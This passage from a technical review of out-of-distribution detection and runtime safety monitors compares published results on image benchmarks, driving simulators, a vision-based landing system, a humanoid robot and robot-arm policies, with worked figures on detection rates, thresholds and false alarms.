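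A betting test can cover many known shifts with little added delay. Suppose it divides its starting capital equally among 100 bets, one for each shift on a list. The right bet then has to grow by an extra factor of 100. For the dusty lens, where the best bet gains about 2% a frame, this takes roughly 230 more frames, or 12 seconds at 20 frames a second. A shift missing from the list is a more serious problem, because all 100 bets might fail to grow.

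In practice, people often choose the class of shifts without saying so. Researchers do it when they pick a test set. Engineers do it when they pick a score, and they usually then set a threshold without knowing what threat it has to catch. Farid and colleagues are an exception, because they define the relevant shifts as those that raise the robot's expected cost. The choice belongs in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate, where people who know the vehicle's hazards can challenge it. A broad class, such as every input more than τ from the training data in some feature space, can include objects that nobody listed, but only if the features separate them from normal inputs. Developers can't check that for a kind of failure they haven't yet seen.

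## Experiments on image datasets

In most published experiments, researchers train a network on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and treat its held-out test images as normal. They then choose a second source of images to represent the shift, treat all of those images as abnormal, and measure how well a detector's scores separate the two groups. This saves work because nobody has to judge the images one by one.

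Experiments usually use three kinds of abnormal images. Novel images show objects that belong to none of the network's classes, such as house numbers for a network that sorts animals and vehicles. Covariate-shifted images are normal test images that researchers have blurred, brightened or pixelated. Adversarial images are normal images with tiny changes, often too small for a person to notice, computed to make the network fail.

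Besides the AUROC, papers often report FPR95, the share of abnormal images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal ones. An FPR95 of 0.16 therefore means a detection rate of 84% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The labels in these experiments record where an image came from, so they don't show whether the network gets it wrong. Two datasets can also differ in camera, resolution or framing, and a detector can do well by picking up those differences alone. Calling the test images normal isn't simple either. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never lie between the training images in the mathematical sense, so a network has to extrapolate even on ordinary test data. One benchmark tries to remove the ambiguity by including only images that two people independently judged to be OOD, though an image that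 is hard for people isn't necessarily hard for the network.

### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues asked how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide. They simulated one by using their knowledge of which set each image came from. They tested 54 scenarios, combining three normal datasets, nine abnormal sets for each and two networks, and counted how many of the networks' wrong answers the detector would reject.

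On novel images, a perfect OOD detector had a precision of 1, because any label the network gives to an object outside its classes is wrong. But the detector's median detection rate for wrong labels was below 93%. The errors it missed were all on normal images, which it accepts by definition. On covariate shifts and attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors, and many of its alarms were on images the network had labelled correctly.

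The brightened CIFAR-10 photographs show how large both effects can be. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 original images and a brightened copy of each, and a perfect detector flags every copy and no original. The network's accuracy on the originals is 93.7%, so it gets 630 of them wrong. At the mildest brightening, its accuracy on the copies is 80.4%, so it gets 1,960 of them wrong. The detector therefore catches 1,960 of the 2,590 errors, or 76%, but only 20% of the images it flags are misclassified (20% precision). At the next brightening level, where accuracy is 55.2%, it catches 88% of the errors with 45% precision. At the strongest, where accuracy is 37.9%, it catches 91% with 62% precision. The copies don't become OOD at any natural point, so researchers could pick any of the three levels, and their choice would change how valuable a perfect detector appears to be for safety.

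The share of novel images also affects how many errors an OOD detector can catch. If half the images are novel and the network gets 6.3% of the normal ones wrong, a perfect detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 1% are novel, most errors occur on normal images and the same detector catches 14%. On an ordinary day, a deployed vehicle is probably closer to the second case.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, based on the Mahalanobis distance, boxes around activations, the softmax probability and the energy score, with the last two tested both with and without clipping large activations. The monitors ranked differently by how well they separated the datasets than by how well they caught errors. For example, the box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD images. The benefit of clipping was also clearest for catching errors. A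 team that chose a monitor from published OOD results could easily choose the wrong one for catching errors.

They suggest fitting a monitor without the training images that the network misclassifies, since these are poor examples of safe inputs. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out such images raised the box monitor's average detection rate for errors only slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision, but it takes very little extra work.

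The study used the best-performing threshold on each test for the five monitors that needed one. Engineers can find that threshold only if they already have labelled examples of the shift.

### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* measures what happens without those examples. The experiments cover 24 monitors, made up of four scoring methods on two networks for each of three datasets, and nine threats of the kinds described above. The monitor's task is to reject wrong answers. The researchers set its threshold using one of four collections of images:

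- normal images only;
- normal images and examples of the threat that the monitor will face;
- normal images and examples of the eight other threats;
- normal images and examples of all nine threats.

The networks get between 7% and 27% of normal images wrong, so normal images alone can be enough to set a threshold at the score that best separates right answers from wrong ones. This method requires correct labels for the normal images, while setting the threshold by a limit on false alarms would not.

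"Best" also needs a definition. The study uses two, and both balance missed errors against unnecessary rejections:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate),

g-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the monitor rejects. In early runs, tuning the threshold by F1 often produced a useless one. If 90% of the images used for tuning are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.9 and a detection rate of 1, so its F1 is 0.95. In 116 of 864 experiments, the threshold rejected every image in the evaluation set. The researchers fixed the problem by repeating images from the smaller group until the two groups were roughly balanced. Combining 24 monitors, nine threats, four collections and two measures gave 1,728 outcomes.

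Thresholds set with examples of the coming threat performed best. Without those examples, thresholds set with a pool of other threats did better than those set with normal images alone when the researchers optimised F1, but worse when they optimised the g-mean. When they compared the better version of each approach, normal images alone gave a higher g-mean, and F1 did not differ significantly. Adding the coming threat to the pool made no significant difference, because its examples were only a small part of the mixture.

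The threshold can make a large difference, as when a monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance to detect an adversarial attack on a CIFAR-10 network. The AUROC is 0.848 in every row because the rows use the same scores and differ only in the threshold.

| Images used to set the threshold | Measure optimised | Detection rate for errors | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% | 0.42 |
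| Normal and the coming threat | F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% | 0.49 |
| Normal and other threats | F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 0.47 |
| Normal only | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% | 0.49 |
| Normal and the coming threat | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% | 0.51 |
| Normal and other threats | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% | 0.57 |

Mixing threats makes it harder to separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones by anomaly score. Some images in the mixture look very strange but are easy to classify, such as a pixelated lorry that is still obviously a lorry, so the network gets them right despite their high scores. Others carry an invisible attack, so they look ordinary and have low scores, but the network gets them wrong. The scores for right and wrong answers therefore spread out and overlap more than they would for any single threat.

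No single threshold works well, because the network classifies some strange images correctly and makes errors on some that look ordinary. Choosing the threshold by g-mean sets it higher, so that fewer of the correctly classified strange images are rejected, but this lets through 38.7% of the errors in the table. F1 gives a lower threshold, which catches more of the errors that look ordinary but causes more false alarms.

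The researchers suggest that a narrower pool, such as several kinds of attack, might help with a new threat of the same type. This seems plausible, but the pool in these experiments included the two other threats from the new threat's group, and they were too diluted to help much. The statistical tests compare ranks, so they show which approach performs better more consistently, but not by how much.

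Researchers commonly choose the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers. This threshold scored worse than the g-mean threshold on both combined measures but raised fewer false alarms. For a vehicle, that reduction may be worth the lower scores. At one image a second, the 28.7% false-alarm rate in the table would mean about 1,030 false alarms an hour, while a 5% rate would mean 180. The study's measures treat missed errors and false alarms as about equally common and equally serious, which is reasonable for comparing methods but not for operating a car.

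The result also casts doubt on other published figures. Researchers often tune a detector on half of the abnormal images and test it on the other half. This amounts to knowing the type of anomaly in advance, so the results probably overstate how well the detector would detect an unexpected one.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Li and colleagues ran experiments to support their objection that feature distances and output scores do not measure whether an input is OOD. In the simplest experiment, they trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Dogs and cats had nearly the same features, so the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A better distance formula would not have helped much, because the features lacked the information needed to distinguish dogs from cats.

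To see how often a network's features lack the information needed to detect abnormal images, Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against three abnormal sets. For each pairing of network and abnormal set, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both normal and abnormal images. No real monitor has the advantage of training on the abnormal images, yet the classifier still made mistakes on the harder sets. These mistakes are good evidence that the features lack much of the needed information. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot.

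A detector may fail to use relevant information that its features contain. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given abnormal set from normal data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one abnormal set made detection worse on the others, so the right directions, like the right threshold, depend on the shift the system will encounter.

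Output scores did poorly at distinguishing ambiguous normal images from abnormal ones. When Li and colleagues limited the normal images to ImageNet photographs showing objects from several classes, the AUROC was about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about striped textures as about normal images, and every output score did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks, output scores detected fewer than 40% of abnormal images on average at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

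They also tested the usual repairs:

- **Combining features and outputs.** Adding the two kinds of score helped with textures for some networks, but it did not consistently beat the better single score.
- **Outlier exposure.** Training on outliers improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers. It also cut the network's accuracy on covariate shifts by over 10%.
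- **An extra class for everything else.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.
- **Uncertainty about the model.** Disagreement between plausible versions of a network's last layer shrank as the training data grew, and detection became worse.
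- **Larger models.** Detection improved with size and with more varied training data. But with the largest model, which had learned from images across the internet, the linear classifier still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest set.

Density models are no better in principle. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which normal data have mean 0, abnormal data have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero ranks every larger number as more abnormal, and its AUROC approaches 0.921. The inaccurate model detects better because the abnormal data happen to be shifted in only one direction. Their model of real features also fitted normal images less well but detected abnormal ones better as they replaced the measured covariance matrix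 with a cruder one.

This evidence makes a convincing case that OOD detection with a classifier has no general solution, which agrees with the impossibility proofs. It is a weaker case against monitors meant to catch wrong answers. An ambiguous photograph may be normal, but the network is more likely to get it wrong, so an alarm would often be useful. Li and colleagues count such alarms as failures, while Guérin and colleagues would count many of them as successes. Both groups agree that the scores do not measure unfamiliarity, but Li and colleagues want detectors that do, whereas Guérin and colleagues want to stop using unfamiliarity as the target.

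For covariate shifts, Li and colleagues would often prefer a network that is robust to the change over one that detects it. Designers build networks whose outputs stay the same when an object moves or the light changes, so using those outputs to detect such changes works against the design.

### Pretrained models on driving scenes

Results are much better on the driving benchmark by Keser and colleagues, whose monitor uses features from a large pretrained model. The normal images are mainly from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, and the abnormal ones come from several other datasets. The best combination was Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects that match a text description, with a normalizing flow. The table compares it with the largest convolutional version of CLIP, also with a flow. The figures are detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, rounded to the nearest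 percent.

| Shift | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards lying on the road | 84% | 63% |
| Synthetic objects added to street scenes | 98% | 57% |
| Light synthetic fog | 64% | 33% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 100% | 79% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 95% | 53% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 100% | 96% |
| Real rain | 65% | 78% |
| Real snow | 96% | 97% |
| Obstacles together with changed surroundings | 100% | 100% |
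| Streets in India | 100% | 100% |

Grounding DINO also detected at least 92% of images in real fog and in darkness. It performed worst on light fog and real rain. Raindrops on the lens alter the image directly, but rain in the scene may only darken the road and add reflections.

Scores from a road-scene network did much worse. Keser and colleagues applied seven standard detectors to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. On real road hazards, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, compared with 0.95 for Grounding DINO. A detector based on the network's gradients had an AUROC of 0.98 on dense fog but only 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on synthetic objects. Pretraining mattered as well as architecture. A network with the same design as Grounding DINO's image encoder, but trained only on ImageNet, detected 95% of images with synthetic raindrops and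 only 47% of those with synthetic objects.

These results contradict Li and colleagues less than they seem to. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes, and Cityscapes covers a far narrower range of normal images than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The driving results also depend heavily on the model. With a flow, the largest version of DINOv2, the model family that still left errors in Li and colleagues' tests, detected only 46% of dense-fog images. Keser and colleagues tried 19 versions of four pretrained models with up to five ways of fitting the features, and the best figures come from comparing these combinations on the test shifts. Grounding DINO with a flow did well on so many shifts that luck probably doesn't explain it, but a team choosing a monitor before seeing the shift could get worse results.

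Some of the perfect scores may come from differences between the datasets. Indian streets have different vehicles and buildings, but the recordings probably also differ in camera and image processing. The results for real weather are more convincing in this respect, because Keser and colleagues included clear-weather images from the same source in both the training data and the normal test data. For road hazards, scoring frames from the same places without the hazard would be a useful check.

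Keser and colleagues also tested whether their scores could identify images that the perception network handles badly. They took three versions of a road-scene network trained on Cityscapes and ran them on the Indian images. They then discarded increasing shares of the images, starting with those that scored as least similar to Cityscapes, and measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. For one version, the overlap rose from 43.6% on all the images to 44.7% on the three quarters most similar to Cityscapes, 46.9% on the closest half and 49.4% on the closest quarter. It rose in the same way for the other two versions. The scores therefore carry some information about errors, although the monitor uses nothing from the perception network.

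The improvement is modest for a monitor that rejects three quarters of the images, and it required a much looser threshold than the one used for the table. With the table's threshold, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate on Cityscapes, the monitor flagged essentially every Indian image, so a car that stopped at each alarm could not have driven. The 100% in the table therefore shows that the monitor can recognise a new country, but its alarms don't help decide when the car can drive there.

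Choosing a looser threshold requires some knowledge of the new conditions. Keser and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it fits the distribution to normal images alone, but they say they use a few normal and abnormal samples to set the threshold. The threshold experiments showed that the choice of threshold can make a large difference.

### Monitors for a landing aircraft

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA lists three targets for monitoring: the model's input, its output, and its "situation representation", meaning the internal features it computes between the two. Input monitors can check operating conditions or look for unusual images. Output monitors can check whether several networks agree, or whether the predicted runway corners form a possible shape. Fewer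 established methods exist for monitoring the internal features.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on the same task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain (ODD). The other two are the monitor of image properties, such as brightness, and the box monitor. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, under a strict rule that counts placing the runway poorly as an error.

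Dario and colleagues report each result as a share of all images. Dividing by the number of wrong and correct outputs gives the rates below.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions (ODD) | 23% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 0.21 |
| Boxes around activations | 20% | 8% | 0.38 |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 0.24 |

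Random alarms would have a precision of 0.20, the network's error rate. The monitors of operating conditions and image properties barely beat that. Dario and colleagues say that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch almost half of the errors. But monitors that raised alarms more or less at random on different images would also catch more errors together than alone. Together the monitors reject 41% of all images, and the error rate on the remaining ones falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The box monitor alone lowers it almost as far, to 18.1%, while rejecting only 11% of images.

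The ODD monitor's alarms are correct by its own standard. It flags aircraft outside the permitted approach path, where the designers never promised that the network would work, even if the network finds the runway. The ordinary test set also has few of the damaged or unusual images that the monitor of image properties is meant to detect.

Dario and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five kinds of damage to the images, each at three levels. In many cases the monitor of image properties now rejected nearly all the errors, but often because it rejected nearly everything. Rejecting nearly everything made sense with the strongest noise, because the network was wrong on 82% of the images. In the densest fog, though, the network was still right on 71%, and the monitor rejected 94% of those correct outputs. The monitor also missed most of the errors on images with a medium level of frosted-glass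 blur, where the network was wrong on 39% of the images and the monitor caught only 16% of the errors.

The box monitor did poorly on damaged images, catching 6% of the errors with the strongest noise. This is possibly because it checks a set of activations for each runway the network finds, so it may have nothing to check if the network finds none. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out obviously unusual images first and leaving the rest to the box monitor. Their results support that order, but they also conclude that all three kinds of monitor reject too many correct outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

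A monitor can also track the internal features in a form that people can inspect. The system in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* predicts where the four corners of a runway appear in an image. Its network splits the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The researchers learned a dictionary of 512 patterns and approximated each patch's description as a weighted sum of at most eight of them. The images came from two simulators and two sources of satellite pictures. Patterns that appeared at similar rates in all four sources, such as runway edges and markings, counted as content. The rest, such as one source's colours, counted as style.

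By the study's measure, content accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance. This is encouraging, but the share did not predict how well a network performed. A second network, without pretraining, had nearly the same share (80%) but a higher average error on test images, at 7.4 pixels compared with 4.4.

The monitor raises an alarm if too few of the important patterns are present. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 patterns, and after an alarm an engineer could look up which ones were missing. However, the abnormal images in this test were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, and the monitor had been trained on similar crops. The test therefore shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in view, but not whether it can detect inaccurate corner predictions. In this application, an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated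 position by hundreds of metres. The median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels, so nearly half of the images counted as normal may have had errors of about two pixels or more.

### Recorded images and a moving vehicle

All of these experiments score images one at a time, but a landing or a drive produces a sequence of images. The box monitor's false-alarm rate on correct outputs was about 8%. Over an approach with 10 images, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 58% if the scores were independent and 8% if they were all the same. The true figure is probably between these, but it can't be determined from shuffled images. The same uncertainty applies to missed errors, which matter more if they are consecutive.

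A fixed dataset also contains only the views that someone recorded. Driving datasets usually come from cars with human drivers, who keep near the middle of their lane. A car that steers by a faulty estimate can end up at an angle to the kerb, where its camera captures views that are missing from the dataset. The taxiing aircraft's errors similarly grew as it approached the runway edge. Testing only on centred views would have underestimated both the network's error rate and the number of unfamiliar images that a monitor had to evaluate.

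The usual measures also average over pixels or images, which gives every error the same weight. They do not distinguish a mislabelled patch of sky from a missed cyclist, or an error at walking pace from one on a motorway. A dataset also cannot show whether an alarm comes early enough to be useful. The recorded images do not change in response to the monitor's output, so these experiments can measure the quality of an alarm but not its consequences. On the road, a car that slows down after an alarm gets more time and a different view, and its perception network might then recover. The car might equally stop in a live lane because of a shadow.

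## Trials in driving simulators and on physical robots

In a closed-loop trial, the model under test steers the vehicle or moves the arm, so its mistakes change its later inputs. One bad estimate may do no harm if the next one corrects it, but persistent errors add up. A car travelling at 30 mph with its heading off by 1 degree drifts sideways by 23 centimetres a second. With 90 centimetres to spare, it leaves its lane after about 4 seconds, even if each steering command looks normal on its own.

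An alarm's lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure it predicts. The lead time needed depends on the fallback. If the fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 mph needs 2.2 seconds and 15 metres to stop. If the alarm left only one second of braking before the car reached the edge of the road, the car would still be travelling at about 17 mph when it got there.

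In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) train a network to predict failures from a robot's recent sensor readings and use PAC-Bayes theory to bound its error rates. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes before the failure, and a single alarm at any point in a successful run makes the whole run a false alarm. Each run counts as one example, so correlated frames do not undermine the bounds. If only 1% of runs fail, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 1% of runs, so they also bound the rates of missed failures and false alarms separately.

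The fallback is to hover or, in a factory, to ask a person for help. In one example, a drone that would have hit an obstacle hidden from its camera stops in time. The limits assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, so they cover new arrangements of obstacles but not a distribution shift.

Fallbacks can also fail, as when a two-legged robot freezes in mid-stride and falls over, or a car stops on a motorway and another vehicle hits it. Testing a fallback requires the monitor to act during the trial, as it did in the taxiing study, where an alarm braked the aircraft. Researchers more often record closed-loop runs and evaluate the monitor on them afterwards. The recorded failures result from the model's own accumulated errors, but the monitor's alarms cannot affect the runs.

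### SelfOracle and the weather in a simulator

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor for cars that steer from camera images. They tested it on three published networks that learn to steer by imitating a human driver. They counted only collisions and departures from the road as failures, because different steering angles can lead to acceptable paths, which makes it hard to say which angle is correct for a given frame.

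SelfOracle's anomaly score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal driving. To set the alarm threshold, Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. For one of the cars, the distribution had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. An engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and calculates the threshold from the fitted distribution. For this car, the threshold is 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%. At run time, the monitor compares the average of the most recent errors with the threshold, so a single odd frame is less likely to trigger an alarm.

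The trial used three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator, with a top speed of 30 mph. Stocco and Calzana chose the shifts themselves, adding rain, fog, snow and a day-night cycle, separately and in combination, and varying the intensity over 60-second periods. The resulting dataset had 765 labelled collisions and departures from the road. An alarm counted only if it came in a window of about 3 seconds ending more than 4 seconds before the failure. At 30 mph, that leaves more than 50 metres in which to react.

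In the paper's detailed results, the best autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 scorable failures (77%) with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of normal windows, or roughly one a minute, since each window lasts about 3 seconds. With the threshold set for 1%, it predicted 56% of failures and raised false alarms in 0.2% of normal windows, or roughly one every 25 minutes. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction of a 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal conditions. DeepRoad, an earlier method, predicted 33% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%.

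Stocco and Calzana also report that SelfOracle can predict failures up to 6 seconds ahead, because its accuracy fell only slightly when they required earlier alarms. They caution that this may be because the weather on the tracks worsened gradually. The false alarms support their caution, since 1,027 of the 1,432 alarms at the looser threshold in altered weather were not followed by a failure at the expected time. The monitor seems mainly to detect bad weather, which lasts for many seconds and makes crashes more likely. It can therefore easily raise an alarm long before a crash, but this doesn't show that it can identify which bad weather will cause one.

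They scored recorded drives and left the fallback for future work.

### Ensembles on the same simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), by members of the same group, compares SelfOracle with monitors that use the disagreement between steering predictions. The comparison used 265 failures from existing recordings. Some occurred in extreme weather, some in milder weather, and the rest in ordinary sunshine with networks that had deliberately introduced faults. The group had originally chosen these conditions for its earlier monitors.

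The table gives the share of failures that each monitor predicted at three lead times. The precision is an average over those lead times and all three sets of recordings.

| Monitor | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 0.78 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 0.96 | 17.7 ms |
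| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 0.37 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 0.60 | 12.8 ms |

Grewal and colleagues consider 3 seconds of warning enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph, which is longer than the 2.2 seconds needed to brake. At that lead time, the small ensemble missed about one failure in six. They also tested ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions that most influence the steering network. It predicted 82% of failures 3 seconds ahead, but its precision was only 0.24 and it was about 105 times slower than the ensembles.

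SelfOracle performed worst on the faulty networks. It predicted 82% of their failures 1 second ahead but only 41% 3 seconds ahead, while the ensemble of five predicted 100% and 81%. The scenery in these recordings is normal, so the autoencoder's error probably rises only once the car has started to leave the road and its camera points in an unusual direction.

Grewal and colleagues built the ensembles from newly trained networks that drove well, and used them to score recordings of drives that other networks had steered. The ensemble therefore measured how much its own networks disagreed about the views the faulty car had reached, so its advantage can't come from measuring the faulty network's uncertainty. Networks trained to steer may respond sooner to an odd angle to the road than an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the whole image.

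These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the threshold that worked best on the same failures. In the most extreme weather, an ensemble of five networks had a precision of only 0.42, compared with 1 for an ensemble of 50.

### A monitor for a humanoid's joints

In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks a humanoid robot's movement 50 times a second, using its joint and motion sensors rather than its camera. They trained the monitor on normal motion in simulation, then ran it on a physical Unitree G1.

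RAPT is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier readings forward in time. At each step, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every sensor channel. In most of the tasks it reconstructs the current readings through a narrow bottleneck, like an autoencoder, but for walking at a commanded speed it predicts them from the previous readings and action. The anomaly score of a channel with reading x is its negative log-likelihood:

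½ log(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²).

A deviation of 0.1 adds 12.5 to the score if σ is 0.02, but only 0.125 if σ is 0.2. The same error therefore adds more to the score in a normally steady joint than in one that varies a lot.

RAPT raises an alarm if any channel's score exceeds its highest calibration value by more than five standard deviations, or if the average over all channels exceeds its own limit. Checking channels separately matters because a fault in one motor may barely change the average. It improved detection more than any other design choice that Munn and colleagues compared. An optional range check catches readings outside fixed bounds. The monitor takes 1.63 milliseconds to run in each 20-millisecond step.

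In simulation, Munn and colleagues injected 15 kinds of disturbance they had chosen, including sensor faults, actuator changes and communication errors. They set each detector's threshold so that 0.5% of normal episodes would trigger a false alarm. RAPT detected 67% to 75% of disturbed episodes, depending on the task. The next-best detector, an autoencoder with memory, detected 30% to 44%.

The trial on the physical robot used another set of staged disturbances, such as pushes, collisions, extra weight and motor failures. With the range check, RAPT raised an alarm in 56 of 63 disturbed runs and in 1 of 15 normal ones. The autoencoder detected 18 of the disturbed runs and raised 2 false alarms. One false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 32%, so this trial is too small to show whether the 0.5% rate from simulation holds on the robot. Another competing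 method, PatchAD, needed a longer history of readings than many disturbed runs provided before a safety stop ended them.

The thresholds for the physical trial came from three one-minute runs on the robot. Thresholds from simulation would also flag constant differences between the simulated and physical robots, known as the reality gap. Flagging these differences is useful during set-up, and RAPT helped to expose badly tuned wrist controls this way. Calibrating on the robot avoids repeated alarms about them, but any fault already present during the three runs is treated as normal.

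After an alarm, the robot can stop, fall in a controlled way or try to recover. The detection figures count alarms, not falls prevented.

RAPT also helps to find the cause. It uses gradients through the recurrent network to calculate how much each recent reading contributed to the final score. This shows which joints behaved unusually and when they started. A language model then receives a summary of this information, the joint movements, a description of the task and, if available, one camera frame. It chooses the most likely cause from a list of 21.

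Munn and colleagues tested this on 16 failures. Given the camera frame, the language model ranked the right cause first in 12 cases and in its top three in all 16. Without the frame, these figures fell to 10 and 14. The test was favourable because RAPT had already detected all 16 failures and the list of causes was fixed in advance. If a failure's cause was not on the list, the model could at best choose the most similar one.

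### Learning from successful runs only

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train monitors on successful runs alone. They do this because a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations has many examples of success and few of failure, and because failures vary. When the arm places a square piece on a peg, for example, the piece can slip out early or late, land at an angle or never leave the table.

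Their best score, logpZO, uses a flow that maps normal observations to Gaussian noise. Computing the exact density would require correcting for how much the flow stretches space, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they leave out that correction and use the squared length of the noise vector, ‖z‖², as the anomaly score. They also tested random network distillation (RND), in which one network is trained on normal data to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. The score is the copying error, which should be larger on unfamiliar data.

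Scores can change during a normal run, for example when the gripper closes on an object, so Xu and colleagues use a threshold that varies with time. Using a form of conformal prediction, they compute the average score at each moment over a set of successful calibration runs and add a margin. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its score stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least 1 − α.

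Xu and colleagues tested distribution shifts that they had chosen themselves. In four simulated tasks, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through each run. In trials with physical robot arms, they pulled a towel while the robot was folding it, started with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, or replaced a white or grey cleaning towel with a green one.

The reported metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. With the best-performing score chosen for each setting, it averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical arms. A team that had to choose one score in advance would probably do worse. Even if both rates were 76%, a monitor on a robot that failed in 10 of 100 runs would raise about 8 true alarms and 22 false ones.

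The logpZO monitor was fast enough to be useful. In simulation, it took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step and usually raised its alarm before an average successful run would have finished. STAC, a method by Agia and colleagues, samples 256 possible plans at each step and checks whether they are consistent with the previous ones. It took 1.45 seconds per step and usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

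Thresholds calibrated under normal conditions worked reasonably well after the simulated camera shift. On the physical arms, they sometimes flagged almost every run in the unfamiliar settings, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. Recalibrating on successful runs from each new setting helped, but engineers would first have to know about the shift and collect runs under it. Xu and colleagues also found that the scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

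### Learning from failures and moving to new tasks

Treating every departure from past successes as a failure is a particular problem for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Users expect these models to attempt new tasks, so unfamiliar inputs are routine. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without further training, current models succeed in only about 30% to 60% of attempts at new tasks.

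Their monitor, also called SAFE, learns from both successful and failed runs. At each step, a small network takes the features from the model's last layer and outputs a failure score. Training needs only a success or failure label for each run, not the time of the failure. Gu and colleagues train one detector on several tasks and test it on tasks it has not seen. In a plot of one model's features, failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that one detector could work across tasks.

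The table gives AUROCs on unseen tasks for three models: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. LIBERO and SimplerEnv are simulated sets of tasks.

| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, scoring each step separately | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| logpZO | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
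| RND | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

SAFE's lead comes from the first and last of the four settings. The older methods did about as well in the other two. Detectors can transfer badly to new tasks. On SimplerEnv, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.88 on the tasks used for fitting but 0.53 on new ones.

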